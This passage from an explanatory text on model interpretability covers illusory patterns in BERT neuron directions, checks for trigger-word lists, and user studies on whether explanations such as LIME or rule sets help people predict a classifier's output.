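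The high figure for random directions is the most worrying, because nobody had reason to expect an arbitrary combination of neurons to mean anything. The figure is high partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also covers only a small part of the language, and the sentences at the extreme differ from one collection to the next. Not all the patterns were illusions, since some neurons had a consistent relationship with particular words across collections.

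The same thing could happen with a list of trigger words. If the top words for a class are "song", "lyrics" and "meaning", a reader may conclude that the classifier recognises questions about music, when the log happens to contain many of them. One simple check is to aggregate attributions on a second log. Another is to mix in lists from randomly chosen groups of queries and ask readers to describe all the lists. If readers find equally convincing themes in the random lists, their descriptions of the real ones are weak evidence about the classifier's rules.

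### Whether explanations help people predict the output

An explanation can also be correct but useless to its readers. Researchers test whether explanations are useful by asking people to predict a model's output with and without them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used two versions of this task. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input.

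The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME improved both kinds of prediction for tabular data, but no method clearly improved both for text. People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped, since they rated a combination of several methods among the best even though it did not noticeably improve their predictions.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a smaller test with film reviews. Each of 30 people saw 40 reviews with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then guessed its output for 20 more reviews without explanations. People who had seen LIME's explanations were right 68% of the time, those who had seen attention weights 69%, and those who had seen random explanations 75%. With so few people, the differences were not statistically significant, but nothing in the results suggests that the real explanations helped.

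*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let people edit texts during the learning phase and see how the predictions and explanations changed, instead of only reading what they were given. Access to explanations still did not improve their accuracy on new texts, which was only slightly better than guessing. This was true even for a linear model over single words, which researchers usually regard as easy to understand.

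These results count against highlighted words more than against rules. A person who sees highlighted words has to work out the general pattern and remember it, while a rule gives both the pattern and the predicted class. Someone who applied a rule set perfectly would predict the classifier's output at a rate equal to the rule set's fidelity, which was 87.6% in the earlier example. Readers will do worse if the list is long, if the order of the rules matters, or if they use common sense to overrule a strange but accurate rule. The failure with the linear model is a reason to expect some loss, since a complete list of word weights is also an accurate description.

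Testing the rule set on its intended readers would show whether it helps them predict the classifier's output. One group would make predictions on held-out queries with the rules, and another would do so without them. The queries should include some that the classifier gets wrong, because a reader who answers correctly will match an accurate classifier most of the time, even without using the rules. Replacing the readers with a language model would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a model can bypass the explanation. It may predict the classifier well because it can classify the queries itself, in which case its score would reveal little about the rules.
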